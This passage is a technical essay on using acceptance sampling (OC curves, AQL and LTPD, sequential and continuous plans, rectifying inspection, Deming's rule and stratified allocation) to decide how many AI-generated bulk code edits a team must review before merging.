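A larger sample takes longer to inspect but can reduce the total work, because rejecting a lot may mean reading every remaining edit. At a hypothetical five minutes per site, 299 sites take 25 hours and 773 take 64. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the average total inspection, when rejected lots are read in full, as n + (1 − Pa)(N − n), where Pa is the probability of acceptance. For the hypothetical lot with ten defects, the average is about 2,840 sites with c = 0, 1,220 with c = 1, 830 with c = 2 and 820 with c = 3. Even if the lot has a single defect, (299, 0) averages 589 inspections, against 473 for the plan that allows one defect.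 The smallest sample therefore saves work only if the team expects a practically flawless lot or has a less laborious response to rejection than reading everything.

### Two points that fix the plan

So far the sample size has depended only on the bad end of the curve, and c has been a free choice. If the team also specifies how often a good lot should pass, the two points on the curve determine both n and c. NIST writes these requirements as two equations. The acceptance probability should be β at the bad rate p₂ and 1 − α at the good rate p₁, where α is the producer's risk of having a good lot rejected. The equations have no simple solution, and they rarely have an exact one because n and c must be whole numbers.

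A computer can find the plan by trying values of c in turn. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. For each c, it finds the largest sample that still passes good lots often enough and the smallest that passes bad lots rarely enough, and it stops as soon as the two are compatible. Suppose the team wants to accept a lot with 0.2% defects at least 95% of the time and a lot with 1% defects at most 5% of the time. The binomial formula gives these limits:

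| c | Largest n that the 0.2% lot allows | Smallest n that the 1% lot requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 299 |
| 1 | 178 | 473 |
| 2 | 409 | 628 |
| 3 | 683 | 773 |
| 4 | 986 | 913 |

The requirements conflict until c reaches 4, when any sample from 913 to 986 satisfies both. The cheapest plan is (913, 4).

That is about three times as many edits as (299, 0) requires, because 0.2% and 1% are fairly close together. The online textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* shows how steeply the sample size can rise as the two rates get closer. For a lot of 500 items, separating a good rate of 5% from a bad rate of 15% takes a sample of 51. Lowering the bad rate to 8%, with the same risks, increases the sample to 226, nearly half the lot.

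Dodge and Romig fixed only the bad point and chose c to minimize the average number of pieces inspected. For their batches of 1,000, this gave a sample of 170 pieces with c = 2. A sample of 73 with c = 0 would protect the buyer equally well, but at the factory's usual defect rate, 28% of batches would go to full inspection, and the average would be about 330 pieces per batch instead of 205. Raising c above 2 also increases the average. A team with no record of how often its model makes mistakes can't do this calculation properly, so choosing two points is more practical for a first bulk edit.

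### AQL and LTPD

The two points are usually called the AQL and the LTPD. The LTPD, or lot tolerance percent defective, is a defect rate so high that the plan should rarely accept a lot that has it. By custom, "rarely" means 10% of the time, though a team can be stricter, as with the 5% used for the 1% LTPD here. The AQL, or acceptance quality limit, is the worst average defect rate the buyer considers satisfactory over a continuing series of lots. Tables may list the same plan under either rate, and *Some Fundamental Concepts in Acceptance Sampling* acknowledges that this has confused some of their users.

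The confusion matters because the best-known tables use the AQL. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* calls it the producer's baseline, the quality at which lots should have a high probability of acceptance. A team that looks up "1%" may wrongly suppose that any lot that passes has at most 1% defects. For a lot of 10,000 items and an AQL of 1%, the military tables at the ordinary level of inspection give the plan (200, 5). Under this plan, a lot with exactly 1% defects passes about 98% of the time, but the hypothetical lot with 200 defects, twice the AQL, also passes about 79% of the time, and a lot with 3% defects passes 44% of the time.

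ISO says its AQL standard is meant to pressure producers, economically and psychologically, through rejected lots, so that they keep their average defect rate at or below the AQL. If 2% of a factory's items were defective, buyers would reject about a fifth of its lots, and ISO's switching rules would soon require tightened inspection or stop the sampling altogether. This protects buyers well over many lots, but not in a one-off migration, which has no later lots to improve.

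A team with a single bulk edit should therefore start from the LTPD. IAQG's *9138 FAQ* (2019), from the aerospace industry's international quality group, similarly advises companies whose engineering documents still specify AQL values to switch to measures of consumer protection. A team that must use an AQL plan can at least calculate the plan's acceptance probability at the defect rate that worries it, or consult the tables of consumer's risk quality in the current edition of the ISO standard.

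### Accepting a lot and estimating a rate

Researchers who study code often take a sample of 350 to 385 items and describe it as giving "95% confidence with a 5% margin of error". For example, in *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) planned to read 350 failures on this basis to learn why refactorings by language models fail their tests. They ended up with 300 because some projects had too few failures. The precision suited their question. They attributed 24.3% of the failures to misunderstood context or hallucination, and little would change if the true share were 20% or 29%.

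The number comes from a formula for estimating a percentage:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence, 0.05 is the margin of error, and 0.5 is the assumed rate, the worst case because it requires the largest sample. Correcting for smaller populations reduces the sample to 370 for 10,000 items and to 350 for about 3,900.

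The margin is five percentage points, whatever the rate. That is tolerable when the rate is 24%, but an estimate of 1% plus or minus five points allows for anything from no defects to 600 among 10,000 edits. The sample is more precise than that when defects are rare, but still not precise enough. Suppose a reviewer reads 370 sites in the hypothetical lot and finds four defects, a rate of 1.1%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.7%, or from 30 defects in the lot to 270. If the team's limit is 1%, it can't tell from this result whether the lot is acceptable.

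Klie and colleagues recommend the exact Clopper-Pearson interval and warn against the simple approximation in many textbooks, which is unreliable when the defect rate is close to zero. If the sample contains no defects, that approximation gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean the whole lot is certain to be free of defects.

Reading 370 edits can still be reasonable. If the team had decided beforehand to accept the lot only if the sample has no defects, a lot with 1% defects would pass about 2% of the time. But a "5% margin" doesn't include such a rule or a value of c. Estimating the defect rate also takes more reading, which the team can skip if it only needs to decide whether to merge. To measure a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, the reviewer would have to read about 1,300 of the 10,000 sites, more than four times as many as (299, 0) requires.

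### Reading in stages

A reviewer who finds one defect in 299 edits will probably want to read a few more before rejecting the lot. Suppose the reviewer extends the sample to 473 edits and accepts the lot if no second defect turns up, because the plan (473, 1) allows one defect. The lot then has two chances to pass, first at 299 edits and again at 473. By the binomial formula, a lot with 1% defects passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that rate.

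A double sampling plan accounts for a possible second sample from the start. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single and a double plan for lots of 1,000. Under the single plan, the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the lot if they contain at most three defects. Under the double plan, the inspector starts with 88 items, accepts the lot if they contain at most one defect, and rejects it if they contain four or more. With two or three, the inspector draws another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is at most four. The risks are nearly the same. A lot with 5% defects passes just under 8% of the time with either plan, and a lot with 1% passes 97% of the time with the single plan and 98% with the double one. The double plan takes an average of about 106 inspections when 1% of the items are defective, 131 at 3%, where the first sample is often inconclusive, and 113 at 5%. Any lot that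 needs the second sample takes 176.

The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea by deciding after every item whether to stop. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues) traces the method to ballistics testing in the Second World War and finds that the American military has underused it since. Wald's test compares two hypotheses, that the defect rate is p₁ and that it is p₂. After each item, it updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis to their probability under the first.

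This example again uses defect rates of 0.2% for the good lot and 1% for the bad lot, with both risks at 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A defective edit is five times as probable in the bad lot as in the good one, so each defect multiplies the ratio by 5. A correct edit is slightly less probable in the bad lot, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992. The inspector rejects the lot when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19, and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19.

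In one hypothetical run, the first 139 edits are correct, which brings the ratio down to 0.33. The 140th is defective, and the ratio jumps to 1.6. No more defects appear, so the ratio falls slowly until it drops below 1/19 at the 567th edit and the inspector accepts the lot. In a second run, the 60th, 130th and 210th edits are defective. The ratio is 3.1 after the first defect, 8.9 after the second and 23.6 after the third, so the inspector rejects the lot after 210 edits. The single plan for the same two points would have required inspecting up to 913 edits.

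*Acceptance Sampling* gives straight-line limits that are equivalent to multiplying the ratios. For these numbers, the inspector accepts after m edits if the number of defects is at most 0.00498m − 1.82 and rejects if it is at least 0.00498m + 1.82. With no defects, the earliest possible acceptance is at the 366th edit, and each defect postpones it by about 201 edits. A lot in which the inspector finds no defects therefore takes more reading than under (299, 0), because this test is designed to reject fewer good lots.

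According to the US Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, Wald's test comes close to the smallest possible average number of inspections when the true defect rate is p₁ or p₂. In the hypothetical example, Wald's approximate formula gives an average of about 550 inspections for a lot with a 0.2% defect rate and 330 for a lot with a 1% rate. These figures are somewhat low because the formula ignores how far the last defect overshoots the limit. The test can run much longer when the true rate is between p₁ and p₂. Klie and colleagues advise stopping at the single plan's sample size, here 913, and applying its value of c.

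BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* permits the method for an isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10%, so a big bulk edit qualifies. But in practice the reviewer must read the sites in the random order they were drawn, jumping from file to file, because sorting them by file would make the first sites read a biased sample. Several reviewers working at once have to keep a common count. And nobody can know in advance whether the job will take a day or a week, which may be reason enough for a small team to prefer a single sampling plan.

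### Acceptance sampling of annotations

Labeling data to train and test machine-learning systems is a precedent outside manufacturing that is quite similar to a bulk edit. People label thousands of texts or images, following one set of instructions but judging each item separately, and experts then check some of the labels. Klie and colleagues found that projects usually chose the number to check without statistical justification and often checked too few. They proposed acceptance sampling instead and, to their knowledge, were the first to study it for this purpose.

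One study tested several plans on two text datasets with known error counts, using 1,000 simulated inspections each. In one dataset, CoNLL 2003, 6.4% of 3,380 sentences had a wrong label for a name. Under the stricter of the study's two settings, which treated a 1% error rate as good and 3% as bad, nearly every sample correctly led to rejection. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have required checking at least 803 sentences. A single-sample plan needed 585, and a sequential plan needed only 92 on average because the error rate was so far above the limit.

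The other collection, the IMDB film reviews, had an error rate of 2.0%, between the good and bad rates, so the verdicts were mixed. Estimation needed at least 992 inspections, the single plan needed 682, and a sequential plan with an upper limit needed 462 on average. Under the looser setting, however, estimation needed as few as 260 inspections, while a single plan needed 305 and a sequential plan without an upper limit averaged 620.

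Klie and colleagues put the saving at up to 50% "while providing the same statistical guarantees". The saving is real, but the guarantees differ in kind, because an interval limits the error of an estimate and a plan limits the probability of a wrong decision. β is the probability that a batch at the bad level passes, although the article describes it as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the good level. The quality of accepted batches also depends on how many bad ones arrive.

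Klie and colleagues' results come from calculations and simulations, and a live annotation project would be a better test. They also assume that errors occur independently, but they are uneasy about this because the same annotator or a difficult text can cause several errors. A simple random sample of individual edits doesn't need this assumption, but it matters when an inspector reads whole files or directories, because each additional edit then adds less information.

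## What to do when a sample passes or fails

When a sample passes, the team corrects any defects it contains and merges the lot. When it fails, the team can't merge the lot as it stands. A company that bought a failed lot of parts would usually send it back to the supplier. If the lot is made up of the company's own clerical records, it may inspect every record from the period and redo the faulty ones, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. A bulk edit is closer to the clerical records, but a model can redo all 10,000 sites overnight, which makes rejection less painful and also easier to abuse.

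### After a failed sample

Correcting only the defects in the sample leaves the unread edits unchanged. The team has to read the whole lot, discard it and generate a new one, or split it. The post on tianpan.co also recommends auditing whatever the same workflow has recently merged, which is easy to forget.

Reading every remaining edit is the most thorough response and the slowest. In the hypothetical lot, 9,701 edits remain after a sample of 299. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 808 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work.

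Splitting makes sense when the defects cluster. Suppose the 299 sampled edits contain six defects, and five are in error-handling code. About 45 of the sampled sites would come from that code, so roughly 11% of them are wrong, against 0.4% of the others. The team could read or regenerate the 1,500 error-handling edits and treat the other 8,500 as a new lot. It still needs a fresh sample from the 8,500, because the old sample suggested the split. There are many ways to divide a lot, such as by directory, file length or original author, and one of them may put most of the defects on one side by luck. (Choosing the groups before sampling avoids this, as the next section explains.)

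### Rectifying inspection

Under rectifying inspection, the team reads every edit in a rejected lot and repairs all the defects. Accepted lots keep the defects in their unread edits, and rejected lots keep none. The average defect rate after inspection, the average outgoing quality or AOQ, is therefore

AOQ = Pa × p × (N − n) / N

where Pa is again the probability of acceptance and p is the incoming defect rate. The table applies the plan (299, 0) to the hypothetical lot, with exact acceptance probabilities.

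| Defects in the hypothetical lot | Chance of acceptance | Average defects left | Average edits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 74% | 7.4 | 2,840 |
| 20 (0.2%) | 54% | 10.9 | 4,720 |
| 33 (0.33%) | 37% | 12.1 | 6,440 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 22% | 10.9 | 7,880 |
| 100 (1%) | 4.7% | 4.7 | 9,540 |
| 200 (2%) | 0.2% | 0.4 | 9,980 |

The average number of defects left after the audit is highest for lots of intermediate quality, because good lots have few defects to begin with and the plan nearly always sends very bad lots to full inspection. When c = 0, this average peaks at an incoming defect rate of 1/(n + 1), here 1/300 or 0.33%. The peak is about 12 defects in 10,000 edits, or 0.12%, and is called the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). The average never exceeds this limit, whatever the incoming defect rate.

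The limit applies to an average over many lots. A lot with 33 defects keeps all 33 if it passes and none if it fails, so it never ends up with 12. A team with a single migration therefore can't treat 0.12% as the maximum defect rate it might merge. Dodge and Romig published two sets of tables. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the LTPD tables protect each lot and need larger samples, while the AOQL tables limit the long-run average.

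A low AOQL can also require many more inspections. The plan (913, 4) has an AOQL of about 0.25%, twice as high, because it accepts more lots of middling quality. But if the hypothetical lot has 20 defects, that plan takes about 1,190 inspections on average instead of 4,720.

All of this assumes that full inspection really removes the defects. If the people reading a rejected lot miss one defect in five, the lot with 200 defects keeps about 40 of them, or 0.4%, more than three times the supposed limit. There is then no limit at all, since a worse lot would leave still more. Readers who have 9,701 similar edits ahead of them may well miss that many, and some of their repairs may introduce new mistakes. (The section on inspectors' errors deals with how many defects people miss.)

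### Regenerating until a lot passes

A factory is under pressure to improve when its lots are rejected, but a model is not, and its operators are under little pressure if another attempt takes one night of computing.

Suppose every run produces a lot so bad that the plan accepts it only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent resubmissions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is true even if the model produces the same diff ten times, as long as someone draws a new sample each time. Moderately bad lots tend to pass sooner. If each run leaves 50 defects in the hypothetical lot, (299, 0) accepts the first attempt 22% of the time, at least one of the first three 52% of the time, and at least one of the first ten 91% of the time.

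Regeneration helps only if some runs are better than others. Suppose half of the runs leave 10 defects in the hypothetical lot and half leave 100, and the team regenerates until a lot passes (299, 0). The accepted lot will have 100 defects about 6% of the time. That figure rises to 37% if nine runs in ten leave 100 defects, and to 100% if all of them do. So before regenerating, the team should have some reason to expect a better lot, such as a repaired prompt.

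The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of attempts, which the team sets before the first run. If the last attempt fails, the team reads the entire lot. An attempt counts even if the inspector stops at the first defect.

The team can also make the plan stricter after each failure. To keep the total risk of accepting a lot with 1% defects within 5%, however many attempts there are, it allows a risk of 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous risk on each later one. With c = 0, the first three samples are 368, 437 and 505 edits, so each sample is about 69 edits larger than the last. The larger samples make good lots fail more often. A hypothetical lot with ten defects passes 69% of the time with a sample of 368 and 60% with 505.

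Every attempt needs a fresh sample. Suppose the team rewrites the prompt to fix the six defects it found, runs the model again and rereads the same 299 sites. They may all be correct now, but the team chose the new prompt because it works at those sites, so the result shows little about the other 9,701. The team can rerun the old sites as often as it likes while it adjusts the prompt, but it needs a sample drawn with a new seed for the final judgement. About nine of the old sites will turn up in the new sample by chance, which does no harm because they make up about 3% of both the sample and the lot.

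### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Under the ISO standard's switching rules, a team that produces lot after lot starts with "normal" inspection and changes plans when recent results give it reason to. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the conditions for changing among the long-established levels:

| Current inspection | Event | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive lots | Tightened |
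| Normal | Switching score of at least 30 | Reduced |
| Tightened | Five consecutive lots accepted | Normal |
| Tightened | Five lots rejected | Discontinue sampling |
| Reduced | One lot rejected | Normal |

The switching score starts at zero and measures how long the producer has done well. If the plan has a c of 0 or 1, each accepted lot adds two points and a rejection resets the score to zero. If c is 2 or more, a lot adds three points if it would also have passed under the next stricter AQL; otherwise the score resets to zero. Reduced inspection requires at least 15 lots in a row that earn points when c is 0 or 1, or at least ten when c is 2 or more. Only a lot's first inspection counts towards the score, so a team can't raise it by regenerating rejected lots.

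For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a sample of 125 with up to 5 defects allowed for normal inspection, 125 with up to 3 for tightened, and 50 with up to 3 for reduced. By the binomial formula, a lot with 3% defects, twice the AQL, passes 83% of the time under the normal plan, 48% under the tightened one and 94% under the reduced one. Reduced inspection detects bad lots poorly, so it is reasonable only while there is good evidence that they are rare. If sampling is discontinued, it resumes only after the producer has improved the process.

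Many teams will never run enough lots for these rules to have much effect. Romboski's 1969 scheme reacts faster. The inspector switches to the tightened plan after any rejection and back to the normal plan after any acceptance. *Attribute Sampling Plans* illustrates it with samples of 20, allowing up to one defect under the normal plan and none under the tightened one. In the long run, lots with 2% defects then pass 92% of the time, compared with 94% under the normal plan alone. Lots with 8% defects pass 28% of the time, compared with 52%.

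The January 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a further stage, skip-lot inspection, in which some lots pass without inspection. Lots are chosen for inspection at random with a fixed probability, so the producer can't tell which ones will be skipped. ISO (2005) had described the procedure in a separate standard, which limited it to suppliers with a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective controls. The new edition covers how both the producer and the product qualify, and includes rules for disqualification and for returning to normal inspection. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that "supplier" in the revised switching rules includes internal suppliers that release products from one process to another. A platform team that runs bulk edits for its colleagues seems to fit that description.

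### When the model or the prompt changes

It is less clear what counts as a producer with a record. ISO tells users to apply its standard separately to each producer or production process. A new model version is a new process in the ordinary sense. A new prompt probably is too, since even a sentence added to prevent one mistake may cause another elsewhere. On this reading, either change resets the switching score to zero and returns the team to normal inspection.

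The old model's clean record isn't evidence that the new model will make fewer mistakes on the team's edits. It may well do so, especially if it is clearly better on public benchmarks, and some teams will therefore find a return to normal inspection too strict, but normal inspection is not a harsh penalty. The greater difficulty is that a team with one lot a week and a small c needs at least 15 weeks to qualify for reduced inspection, and by then it may have changed its model. To keep its record, the team can pin the model version and leave the prompt unchanged, but then it forgoes improvements.

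The code also changes between lots, as raw material can in a factory. The same model with the same prompt may do well on a hundred tidy services and badly on the old billing system, so a good record on the tidy services doesn't justify skipping inspection of the billing system.

A one-off migration has no record of earlier lots, so switching rules can't be applied to it. ISO publishes a companion standard for isolated lots like this and for series too short for switching rules. Its plans limit the chance of accepting a lot at a chosen bad rate, usually to about 10%. The standard has no entry for a bad rate of exactly 1%, so the user takes the next stricter one, 0.8%. For lots of 3,201 to 10,000 items, this gives the plan (315, 0), which is very close to (299, 0).

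### Continuous sampling of pull requests

Some bulk work never forms a lot. For example, an agent may open a few pull requests every day for months, and holding them back to make a batch would delay them all. Harold Dodge devised a sampling plan for continuous production in 1943. According to *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956), the plan was meant to keep the percentage of defective units in accepted product below a specified low limit, and it works only if inspection doesn't destroy the product. Reading code meets that condition.

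The plan has two settings, a run length i and a fraction f. The inspector begins by reading every unit. After i units in a row without a defect, the inspector reads only a random fraction f of the units that follow. If one of those is defective, the inspector immediately goes back to reading every unit until another i in a row are correct.

Suppose the 10,000 edits in the hypothetical lot arrived as a stream of pull requests, with i = 100, f = 10% and a steady defect rate of 2%. On average, the reviewer reads about 327 edits to reach 100 correct ones in a row, then reads 50 of the next 500 or so before finding another defect. The reviewer thus reads about 377 of every 827 edits, or 46%, and about 109 of the 200 defects get through. If the defect rate were 0.1%, the reviewer would read only 11% of the edits and about nine defects would get through. The AOQL is about 1.1%, at an incoming defect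 rate near 2.1%.

These settings are far more lenient than (299, 0), and a team that wants a stricter limit has to choose a longer run or a larger fraction. The figures also assume a steady defect rate, although statisticians soon developed variants that don't require this. Each workflow needs its own count, since a run of correct documentation fixes doesn't justify relaxing the inspection of database changes. Someone also has to be available when full inspection resumes, or pull requests will pile up when they most need reading.

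### Mood's theorem and Deming's rule

The strongest critic of acceptance sampling was the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who relied partly on a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. Mood showed that if each unit is defective with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. If that probability is already known, the sample provides no information about the unread units.

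If a model gets each edit wrong with a known, independent probability of 2%, a sample doesn't help predict the number of defects in the rest of the lot, just as past tosses of a coin with a known bias don't help predict later ones. After a reviewer reads 299 edits from a lot of 10,000, the 9,701 unread edits will have 194 defects on average, whether the sample had none or twelve. Accepting some of these lots and rejecting others based on their samples would be no better than choosing at random.

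Deming concluded that a buyer should inspect either every unit or none, depending on the defect rate p. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one unit and k₂ the cost of the damage if a defective unit gets through. Skipping inspection costs p × k₂ per unit on average, so it is cheaper to inspect nothing if p is below k₁/k₂ and everything if p is above it.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television with a bad one, so testing every circuit saved money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted about $17.76 on every set of 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual error rate was 0.1%, so checking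 every transaction was cheaper.

Suppose each site in a bulk edit takes five minutes to read, and a defect that escapes review takes 500 minutes to trace and repair. The break-even defect rate is again 1%. Reading all 10,000 edits takes 833 hours. Reading none of them leads to 1,667 hours of repairs if the lot has 200 defects, but only 83 hours if it has ten.

The team doesn't know which lot it has. Deming's rule needs an accurate and stable defect rate, and finding it requires inspecting units, as Puntel observes in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (1995), a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors. The costs are also hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the formula but says that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of k₂ and is hard to quantify. Puntel adds that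 an analyst without good figures may overestimate k₂ and so make full inspection the usual practice.

Mood's theorem also stops applying when the rate is unknown, because the sample is then evidence about the rate, and so about the unread edits. Suppose a new prompt is equally likely to have an error rate of 0.1% or 2%, with independent errors at either rate. Before anyone reads the sample, the expected number of defects in the 9,701 edits outside it is about 102. If all 299 sampled edits are correct, that number falls to about 10. It rises to about 115 if two are defective, and to nearly 190 if three are.

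It can also save time. Suppose, as before, that the hypothetical lot is equally likely to have ten defects or 200, and that reading finds every defect. Reading nothing leads to an average of 875 hours of repairs, and reading everything takes 833 hours. If the team applies (299, 0) and reads the rest only when the sample fails, the average is about 567 hours. Allowing one defect in the sample lowers it to about 490. Sampling takes less time here than either of Deming's options because only the bad lots are worth reading in full, and the team can't tell beforehand which those are.

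Simulations support part of this reply. *The applicability of acceptance sampling with respect to process stability and control* (1994) found that when unusual causes occasionally disturbed production, the number of defects in the sample was typically correlated with the number in the rest of the lot, even if the factory monitored the process closely. But under such monitoring, the correlation was generally too weak to make acceptance sampling worthwhile. The study also found that a model with one defect rate for each lot, like the calculation above, overstates the correlation if the process can change partway through a lot. This is another reason not to mix model versions or prompts within a lot.

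A first bulk edit with a new prompt is very unlike a closely monitored factory, but Deming's objection becomes stronger if a team uses the same model and prompt on similar code for months and the defect rate hardly changes. Baudin gives the extreme example of a supplier that has delivered a million parts with three defects. Its next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being perfect without any inspection, and a clean sample of 260 raises that only to 99.7%. Baudin would still treat a single new defect as strong evidence that something had changed, and would inspect every incoming part until the supplier's performance recovered.

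## Dividing edits by code context before sampling

In the previous section's hypothetical failed sample, five of the six defects were in error-handling code, and the reviewer had read only about 45 edits of that kind. A team that expects such a pattern can divide the sites into groups, called strata, before sampling, and then draw a separate random sample from each. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (2024) notes that researchers prefer this method, stratified sampling, when the groups may have different averages.

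Each site must belong to exactly one stratum, so the team needs a rule for overlaps, such as counting a payment site in concurrent code as a payment site. A script should apply the rule, because a model may sort the same site differently on different runs, as one did when sorting Bloomberg's software packages.

### Features that predict errors and features that predict harm

A script can measure many features of a site that might affect the model's error rate:

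| Feature | Why the defect rate may differ |
|---|---|
| Programming language | The model's training data contained less code in some languages, and some compilers catch fewer mistakes |
| Surrounding construct | Inside an error handler or a loop, the right edit may depend on what happens when the call fails |
| Data flow | The value may pass through several functions, so code far from the site can make the edit wrong |
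| Test coverage | A mistake is more likely to survive where no test runs the code |
| File length | The code that matters may be a thousand lines from the site |
| Edit shape | An edit unlike all the others may be a special case |
| Distance from the prompt's examples | The model may copy an example where it doesn't fit |

Most of these are reasonable guesses, but *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (Alves, Montandon and Hora, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 move 40 real tests from one Python testing framework to another. They ran each test through 12 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, for a total of 480 attempts. They had labelled 30 of the migrations simple and ten complex, but the labels were only mildly informative, as the migrated tests ran successfully in 51% of the simple attempts and 40% of the complex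 ones.

The project mattered much more than the difficulty of the migration. Ansible and redis-py each supplied 13 simple migrations. In Ansible, 167 of 168 attempts passed, including those on one complex migration, while all 156 failed in redis-py. The redis-py tests relied on a shared, carefully prepared database connection, which the models replaced with their own connections. The 156 failures are therefore closer to one repeated mistake than to 156 separate pieces of evidence. The models are also old by now, and running the tests exposed these failures, so an inspector would never have seen them. Still, a team that had divided the sites by difficulty would have missed the larger difference between projects.

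Alves and colleagues also found that when the prompt contained one worked example of a migration, the models tended to add its setup code to tests that didn't need it.

Corchero and colleagues cite RepoMod-Bench, a benchmark on which pass rates fell from 91.3% for repositories under 10,000 lines of code to 15.3% for those over 50,000. This is only weak support for grouping individual edit sites by file length, because the benchmark concerns work on entire repositories.

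The damage a wrong edit would do depends on what the code controls, how many people rely on it, and how soon somebody would notice, none of which these features measure. A long, untested script that formats an internal report may have a high defect rate but do little harm, while a mistake in login code could do serious harm even if that code is short and well tested. Teams often combine defect rate and possible harm into a single "risk" label, but they call for different responses. Differences in defect rate affect how many edits to sample from each group, while serious possible harm may be a reason to review every edit instead of sampling.

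### Context in Bloomberg's migrations

Bloomberg's two campaigns of 2026 show how much results can vary between kinds of code within one company. Corchero and colleagues sorted 1,880 Python packaging tasks into 18 "archetypes", groups of repositories that share a structure and need the same approach. Three archetypes, with 337 tasks between them, had their own prompts and checks. The pipeline produced a pull request for 80.2% of the tasks in the simplest archetype, where a package lacked only some descriptive metadata. The figure was 56.5% for packages that used only the old packaging system and 54.5% for those with broken packaging.

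Most of the missing pull requests were left out on purpose, because the pipeline was designed not to open one when it found something it couldn't migrate safely, such as a dependency it couldn't resolve. A lower percentage may therefore reflect this cautious design as well as the difficulty of the migration, so these percentages aren't ordinary success rates, let alone one minus a defect rate.

Owners merged 34.2% of the pull requests in the C++ campaign and rejected 8.1%. In the Python campaign, they merged only 10.5% and rejected 21.8%. The engineers attribute much of the gap to what they call the depth of validation, meaning how far an error can get before a check catches it. The C++ pipeline checked the extracted data, built the project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request. A Python package could build correctly and display its help text but still contain a wrong dependency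 that caused a failure only after the owners had deployed it.

But merging depends on more than correctness. The migrations had no deadline, and the C++ campaign had started earlier and had a part-time engineer assigned to support its reviews. Owners rejected the Python pull request in 51 repositories but later completed the migration themselves in 34 of them, and 14 of those migrations reused most of the rejected changes. The merge figures therefore can't establish a defect rate, or even which campaign had more wrong edits.

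Validation depth is still a promising feature for sorting sites, because the defects in a frozen lot are the ones the automatic checks missed. Even if the model errs equally often in two groups, their defect rates can be very different when one has a thorough test suite and the other has no checks.

### The stratified estimate

Let Nₕ be the number of sites in stratum h, nₕ the number the reviewer inspects there, and xₕ the number of defects found. The estimated defect rate of the lot is the average of the strata's sample rates, weighted by size:

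p̂ = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (xₕ/nₕ)

If pₕ is the true rate in stratum h, the variance of this estimate is very nearly

V = Σ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

The strata's variances add because the samples are independent. The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ falls to zero when the reviewer reads a whole stratum, since that stratum then has no sampling error. Differences between the strata don't appear in the formula because stratification fixes the number of edits sampled from each one. In a simple random sample, the number of edits from the difficult code varies by chance, which adds error.

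### Dividing 300 inspections

With proportional allocation, each stratum gets the same share of the inspections as it has of the sites. But when defect rates are below 50%, a stratum with a higher rate is harder to estimate, so giving it a larger share makes the overall estimate more precise. For a fixed number of inspections, the variance of that estimate is lowest when one more inspection would reduce it by the same amount in every stratum. This happens when nₕ, the number of inspections in stratum h, is proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where Nₕ is the stratum's number of sites and pₕ is its defect rate. This is called Neyman allocation.

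Suppose the team assumes defect rates of 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 5% for the four kinds of code in the hypothetical lot. The lot would then have 56 defects, instead of the 200 assumed elsewhere. The products Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) are about 357, 149, 98 and 11, which add up to about 616. Plain calls therefore get 58% of the 300 inspections, or 174.

| Stratum of the hypothetical lot | Sites | Assumed defect rate | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
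|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calls | 8,000 | 0.2% | 240 | 174 |
| Error-handling code | 1,500 | 1% | 45 | 73 |
| Concurrent code | 450 | 5% | 13 | 48 |
| Payment or login code | 50 | 5% | 2 | 5 |

The estimate's standard error is 0.35 percentage points with Neyman allocation and 0.42 with a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need about 440 edits to match Neyman allocation. Proportional allocation barely helps, because when defects are this rare, nearly all the variance is within the strata.

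The weights are essential when the sampling is uneven. Suppose the reviewer finds one defect in the 73 error-handling edits, three in the 48 concurrent ones, and none elsewhere. The weighted estimate is 0.15 × 1/73 + 0.045 × 3/48, which is 0.49%, or about 49 defects in the hypothetical lot. Without weights, four defects in 300 edits would give an estimate of 1.3%, or 133 defects.

If some edits take longer to read than others, dividing each product by the square root of the reading time per edit gives the most precise estimate for a given number of hours. Edits to concurrent code that take four times as long to read as the others would get half their previous weight.

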